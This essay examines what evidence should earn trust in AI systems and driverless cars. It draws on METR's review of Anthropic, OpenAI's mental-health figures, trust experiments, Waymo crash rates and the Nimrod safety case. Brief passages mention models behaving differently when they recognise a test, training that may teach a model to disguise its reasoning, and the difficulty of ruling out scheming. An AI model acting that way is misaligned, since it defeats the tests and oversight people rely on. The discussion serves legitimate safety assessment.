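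In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

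The press was less cautious than the reviewers. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Brinsa gives a narrower account, in which most of the METR staff involved thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

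### More than a million people a week

Few members of the public read risk reports, but many heard about a percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025. In a blog post about ChatGPT and mental health, the company estimated that 0.15% of people who used the chatbot in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users:

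800,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,200,000 people

The Guardian and TechCrunch both reported that more than a million people a week were having such conversations. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Jason Nagata, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the BBC that such a small percentage could still be quite a few people.

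The reporters' arithmetic was right, but the total was easy to misread as the number of people ChatGPT had harmed. The 0.15% is the rate at which users showed signs of distress rather than a failure rate, and many of those users would have been in distress anyway.

OpenAI also published a figure closer to a failure rate. In tests based on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a valid estimate of bad responses per week. Neither the test result nor the 1.2 million figure shows how many distressed users received a harmful answer, which a worried parent would most want to know.

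The 0.15% is also hard to measure. If OpenAI's method mistakenly flagged just one in 1,000 of the other users, they would account for about 800,000 of the people counted, or two-thirds of the total. The method could also miss people who hinted at their plans without stating them. OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could have a large effect on the results.

In the New York Times, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, criticised the figures for a different reason. OpenAI had said it had reduced its chatbot's mental health risks, but it had not published earlier rates for comparison. Adler wanted the company to prove its claim and report such figures regularly, which would add to the statistics rather than replace them.

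### What reviewers, officials and the public asked for

METR's reviewers also wanted better numbers. They asked Anthropic for larger surveys, an answer option below 1%, and tests hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. But they wanted other evidence too, such as predictions that could turn out to be wrong, a fuller record of incidents, and experiments on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. They suggested keeping some tests out of development, so that Anthropic could not improve a model's score without improving the model. DeepMind's reviewers asked for a list of hazards, a description of where people would use the system, and a statement of when the argument would no longer hold.

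Officials have focused more on past failures. After Anthropic disclosed its cybersecurity incidents, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company, then wrote again about questions it had not fully answered. His office asked which models and dates the search of 141,006 test runs had covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. California officials similarly asked Waymo for proof that its cars could handle construction zones.

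These requests overlap most on incidents. METR told Anthropic in 2025 that a claim to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into looking for them. Casar made much the same point when he asked whether there were only three incidents, and he was right to ask because there was a fourth.

The reviewers and officials differ more on dangers that have not yet caused harm. A lawmaker can ask about an attack on a real website without knowing much about AI, but is unlikely to ask whether a survey should offer an answer below 1%, or whether training taught a model to disguise its reasoning. The reviewers' technical questions matter most for harms that are too serious to address only after they happen.

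They also want different people to see the answers. METR can do much of its work with confidential documents, while Casar wanted to know which events Anthropic had disclosed to the government, the victims and the public. Anthropic's current arrangement gives METR more of what it wants than it gives him. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require developers of advanced models to use outside evaluators and to disclose risks and incidents continually. Such a law could give both groups some of what they want, but officials would still have to decide how much evidence a company may keep secret.

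## Would other evidence win people's trust, and would that trust be deserved?

METR's reviewers and California's officials, whose job is to assess evidence, asked companies for more than failure rates. But most people who use an AI system will see no more than an explanation of its answer, a certificate or a news story about an accident. Researchers have often tested whether these make people trust AI more, but less often whether people then trust it when they should.

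### Explanations

Explanations seem to raise trust a little. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

0.2² = 0.04

About 96% of the variation in trust was therefore related to other things. The results also differed between studies much more than they would by chance. And a correlation cannot show that the explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may think better of its explanations.

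Single experiments can produce far larger effects. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with help from an AI system, then rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. The gap between the lowest and highest averages is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research and may not hold up in a larger study. Novices responded most to whether an explanation was present, while experts' trust matched the quality of the systems they used.

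Extra trust helps people only if the answers are right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Providing sources worked better because it reduced reliance on incorrect answers while increasing reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

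The invented figures below follow that pattern, for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| What people see | Right answers they accept | Wrong answers they accept | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 70% | 40% | 12.5% |
| The answer and an explanation | 80% | 50% | 13.5% |
| The answer and its sources | 75% | 30% | 9.1% |

A company that measured only how often people accepted its model's answers would choose the explanation, although it produces the worst mix of accepted answers.

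In these experiments, an explanation is an argument that the answer is correct, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. A model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations protect people from bad advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a patient can't check a chatbot's explanation that a dose is "standard for adults", but could quickly check the dose if the chatbot linked to the right page of a pharmacists' table. Most of the earlier experiments used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, so the results may differ for a long letter or a treatment plan.

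### Certificates and proofs

Few users could check a whole AI system themselves, even with good sources. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company's internal checks cannot show outsiders which systems deserve trust, and that independent certificates based on results could. This is plausible for professional buyers, who can find out what a certificate covers, but it may not work for ordinary customers.

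In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. For one group, the adviser was a computer program, with no mention of quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, an agency best known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified the program. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the program worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

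A mathematical proof is about as far from a failure rate as evidence can get. Testers try some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. For an investment program, it might establish this:

for every customer x: if x wants to avoid risk, the program gives x a low-risk portfolio

Such a proof does not guarantee that the investments will make money, but it rules out one kind of failure completely. It made almost no difference to trust:

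| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no checks mentioned | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified program | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Program with a proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three programs. The higher median for the program with a proof may be a real effect, but people chose such different amounts that chance could easily explain it.

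The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text named the market as one cause of the result. People therefore gave more weight to the weaker evidence. Suppose that a good adviser makes money in 80% of five-year periods and a poor one in 65%. If the adviser starts with a 50% chance of being good, a gain should raise that chance only to 55%, and a loss should lower it to 36%.

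The experiment was not a completely fair test of certificates. Nobody could lose real money, and the text about TÜV warned that certification did not ensure the program worked correctly. The researchers gave only a short description of the proof. But an earlier study by Wischnewski and others also found that certification labels for AI had no effect on trust. Seals on shopping websites have been better at winning trust, perhaps because shoppers had a simpler worry about whether the site was genuine.

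People who read about the proof felt they had a clearer idea of how the program worked, rating this at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the program with no checks. But the description contained nothing about how the program chose investments. A certificate or proof could make customers more confident in their understanding without improving it.

People's trust may depend more on who vouches for the evidence than on what kind of evidence it is. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes interviews about AI labels in which the main sources of trust seemed to be a responsible certifying authority and people's own experience of using a system. Atf and Lewis mention a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon emissions. Detailed accounts of the calculations did little to change how residents saw the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather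 than a company seeking profit, had made it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar preference from an experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Participants chose between policies that differed in several ways at once, so that researchers could work out which features affected their choices. People generally preferred public oversight to self-regulation and put safety ahead of innovation. This doesn't show that a government certificate would persuade them to trust a particular product. Interviews with professional AI auditors, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), suggest that differences between auditors' methods can reduce users' trust.

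### Supervisors, incidents and safe rides

A human supervisor seems to reassure people. Patients in Longoni's experiments no longer resisted medical AI when it only advised a human who made the decision. Whether the supervisor deserves that trust depends on what the supervisor can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) distinguishes three threats to people's sense of control when officials use AI: nobody can properly assess its decisions, nobody can fully contest them, or the state comes to depend on it. A benefits officer who approves 300 computer decisions a day may reassure the public but have no time to assess any of them.

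It is less clear whether people reward companies for disclosing incidents, and there seem to be no good experiments on this for AI. The robo-adviser results suggest that bad news reduces trust even when the adviser is not entirely to blame. Zvi Mowshowitz responded with both respect and doubt to Anthropic's August risk report, which revealed the gap in its biological weapons filters. His response was fair, but it gives a company a mixed reward for honesty. A rival with the same gap could keep quiet and lose nothing unless somebody found out, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

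Direct experience can also persuade people without giving them much evidence. Suppose someone takes 200 five-mile trips in a driverless taxi without an accident. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A taxi with ten times that rate would still have about a 96% chance of completing all 200 trips without an injury crash. The passenger has learned whether the ride is comfortable and how the car handles her streets, but almost nothing about the risk of injury. Crash statistics are far better evidence of that risk, though she may find them unconvincing.

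### Does a decision have to look right?

If people respond so strongly to weak evidence, it is unclear how much their acceptance should count. Charles Nesson, who invented the prison yard case, argued in 1985 that it should count for a great deal in court, because the public must be able to accept a verdict as a statement of what happened. If a court declares that Blue Bus hit Mrs. Brown, people learn that a bus company has to pay when it injures someone. But if the court declares only that Blue Bus probably hit her, because the company owns most of the buses, people may conclude that the court has just made a sensible bet.

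Shaviro replied that this puts the appearance of justice above accuracy. In a rape trial that depends on whether the woman consented, a false conviction punishes an innocent man and a false acquittal may humiliate a victim. A verdict that sounds certain does not reduce either injustice. He examined five moral arguments for refusing statistics, including the claim that courts should not gamble with people's liberty and the claim that jurors must actually believe in the defendant's guilt. He concluded that each was in effect an argument for making the risk of error less obvious. Eyewitness testimony can be wrong as often as statistical evidence, but it comes without a stated error rate.

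The same discomfort could distort decisions about AI. If a company publishes a rate that implies 500 harmful answers a day, critics can accuse it of knowingly harming 500 people. A competitor that never counted its harmful answers may be doing more damage, but critics have no figure to quote against it. If officials were stricter with the first company, they would discourage the whole industry from measuring harmful answers.

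A safety case contains no verdict on a past event for the public to believe, but Nesson's argument still has some practical force because people who distrust a safe system may refuse to use it or campaign to ban it. Regulators can reasonably count these reactions among the likely consequences of a decision. Making acceptance the goal would be a mistake, though. Judging by the robo-adviser results, a developer who cared only about acceptance would advertise one good period and not bother with the proof.

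### The cost of waiting

A year after calculating that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death, Nidhi Kalra warned that a long wait could also cost lives. For RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), she and David Groves modelled American road deaths under 500 possible futures. In one example, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

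RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths.

Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of the miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would prevent about 26,600. The case for an early start therefore depends on wider use making the cars improve faster. This is plausible because software can learn from unusual situations that only appear after many miles. But a company might learn much of this by running a smaller fleet and investigating each incident carefully.

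Kalra herself did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

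RAND treated two levels of safety as nearly perfect, the lower being 75% safer than the average driver. On surface streets, Waymo's taxis have already passed that lower level, at least for injury crashes, so delaying them there would be harder to justify than delaying the cars that Kalra and Groves imagined. But Kalra and Groves's argument applies to deaths, for which Waymo does not yet have a meaningful comparison.

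Defenders of opaque medical tools similarly point out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. They conclude that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, a patient should choose a diagnostic program that has repeatedly proved more accurate over a less accurate one that doctors can explain.

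This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation in every case, but its supporters still want much more evidence than a failure rate. They would restrict each program to tasks on which researchers have tested it, try it on varied groups of patients, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards.

A well-known example shows why the restriction matters. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home might have killed people. Testing the model on the decision doctors meant to make would have exposed the problem. But someone has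 to notice that predicting deaths under usual care is different from deciding who can go home, and this is easier with a model people can inspect. A slightly less accurate model might also do more good if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

### When to ask for more

More evidence is worth waiting for when it is likely enough to change the decision. Suppose an AI medical adviser would prevent ten serious harms a month, so a two-month review would let 20 happen. If the review has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause 1,000 harms, it would prevent 50 on average, which justifies the delay. With only a 1% chance, it would prevent ten on average, fewer than the delay would allow. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but regulators can at least ask what a review might find and what people will do in the meantime.

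A review is more likely to find a problem if the published rate comes from unrepresentative conditions. Driving on surface streets differs from driving on freeways, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Both are reasons to doubt the rate itself, so someone who cares only about saving lives should take them as seriously as anyone else.

Totals also don't show who gets hurt. Suppose a software update prevents 20 injuries to passengers and causes five to road workers. A model like RAND's would count the net drop of 15 as an improvement. But unlike the passengers, the workers didn't choose the taxi and get nothing from the ride. They have a good claim to protection if the taxis put them in more danger than human drivers do, but their objection is much weaker if the danger is lower, even though they never agreed to share the road with the taxis.

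A company that regulators judged only on its average would also have little incentive to fix individual hazards. Waymo had 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024, a reduction of 82.1%. If its engineers had fixed a hazard that caused one of those crashes, the reduction would have been 82.2%. The company would gain even less from fixing a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone. Lawsuits and recalls provide some of the missing incentive. So did the freeway order, because it made Waymo's return depend on fixing one particular problem. The order also let the taxis keep running on surface streets, so the delay did fairly little harm.

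### When the document replaces the safety

People who ask for a safety case may get only a document. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled finding, when he led the official inquiry, that none of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Its writers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230. They had failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could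 reach a pipe at 400 degrees. Officials signed the safety case off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The same passage blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People relied on this record while writing the document that should have tested whether the record was a good guide. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis.

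Independent advice did not prevent this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the engineering company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. An outsider who reads the paperwork without examining the aircraft or talking to the people who repair it can miss the same things as the authors. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what staff were doing.

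Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. But he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety, and to have short ones written with the crews and mechanics. Industry has not always followed this advice. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* criticises the safety cases for offshore installations, which it says are now 400 to 800 pages long and will be read by very few of the workers they protect.

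AI developers could make the same mistake, and they have less experience to learn from. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that asking researchers for a safety case makes them look for reasons to think a model is safe. He expects companies to go ahead even if the argument fails, so researchers will be under pressure to make the argument look as good as possible. He would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, the views of staff and places where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. Outside experts would comment on the report and say whether the company had removed anything important from the public version.

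The main objection is that developers should have to show that a model is safe, whereas with a risk report they might go ahead because nobody had proved that it was dangerous. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but doubts that a badly argued safety case would make anyone stop a company. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he also argues that ruling out scheming with known methods will be hard, so companies may have no good safety argument if very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

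He is probably right about the pressure, but changing the name will not remove it. Even in a document it called a risk report, Anthropic included a survey of 16 employees in which it followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk. Having to complete an argument also has some benefit, because a researcher who must explain why a model is safe has to consider faults that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use. A collection of evidence can leave those faults out.

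Haddon-Cave wants a safety case short enough for a mechanic to use, while Greenblatt wants one that contains all the significant information about risk. A developer could do both by giving the decision-maker a short argument and reviewers the full evidence. Whether the work changed anything is a better sign of quality than length. If writing a safety case has never delayed a release, narrowed a model's permitted uses or led to a new safeguard, its authors may have settled on the conclusion before they started.

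### From a verdict to a prediction

A safety case is a prediction, not a finding of blame like a verdict against Blue Bus. Whoever accepts a safety case can also set conditions, limit their acceptance to six months or withdraw it the next week, while a jury can't do any of this with a verdict. We therefore need to work out which reasons for distrusting statistics in court also apply to AI.

The objection that statistics fail to treat a defendant as an individual mostly doesn't apply to AI safety cases, because nobody is on trial. But people exposed to the risk, such as the road workers or a patient with an unusual illness, can still ask whether anyone considered their situation.

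Statistics also suit a regulator's decision better than a jury's. Jones's jury has to decide about one prisoner, but a regulator approving a fleet of taxis decides about millions of rides together, which is what a crash rate describes. Her main problem is whether future rides will resemble past ones. A parent in Austin who wants to know how the taxis behave around stopped school buses is closer to the jury's position, because the average includes so much driving that is irrelevant to his question.

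Applied to a future crash, Thomson's demand for a causal connection becomes a demand for evidence about what would cause or prevent it. Her example of the Red Cab drivers' drunken party is evidence of this kind, and so is a test of a driverless taxi on a track with a closed lane.

Sensitivity matters more for AI models than it did in court. Enoch and Fisher could dismiss it as a fetish because the 99% in the prison yard was correct whether or not the evidence was sensitive. Nobody guarantees the corresponding figure for an AI model, so a developer who wants accurate conclusions needs tests that a dangerous model would probably fail.

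Normic support carries over less well. It helps when a failure surprises engineers, because they will look for the cause and may be able to remove it. But it would be wrong to choose a system whose rare failures would be surprising over one that harms fewer people, because a wrong dose harms a patient just as much when the mistake is hard to explain.

The doubt about the model that Steele and Colyvan describe grows when the question is about the future. The bus company's market share only had to be accurate for one street on one day, while a developer's failure rate has to stay accurate through new software, new users and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

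The argument from incentives is also stronger for AI companies. Chiao doubted that many prisoners would adjust their behaviour to the law of evidence, but AI companies employ people to find out what regulators require. If regulators ask only for an average, companies will work on improving the average. If regulators ask only for a document, companies may produce one as inadequate as the Nimrod safety case.

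Krauss's complaint about the harm done by refusing good statistics applies at least as strongly to driverless taxis as it does in court. When a regulator rejects a driverless taxi that is safer than human drivers, people keep travelling with human drivers, and some of them get hurt. That harm is a reason for regulators to demand more evidence only about the hazards and places where it could change their decision.

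After an accident, most of the courtroom comparison applies again. A road worker who sues after a driverless taxi hits her has to prove what that taxi did, and perhaps that the company was careless. The average crash rate will help her about as little as the market share helped Mrs. Brown. The safety case might help her more, because its hazard list and test records could show what the company knew about closed lanes before it sent the taxi out.
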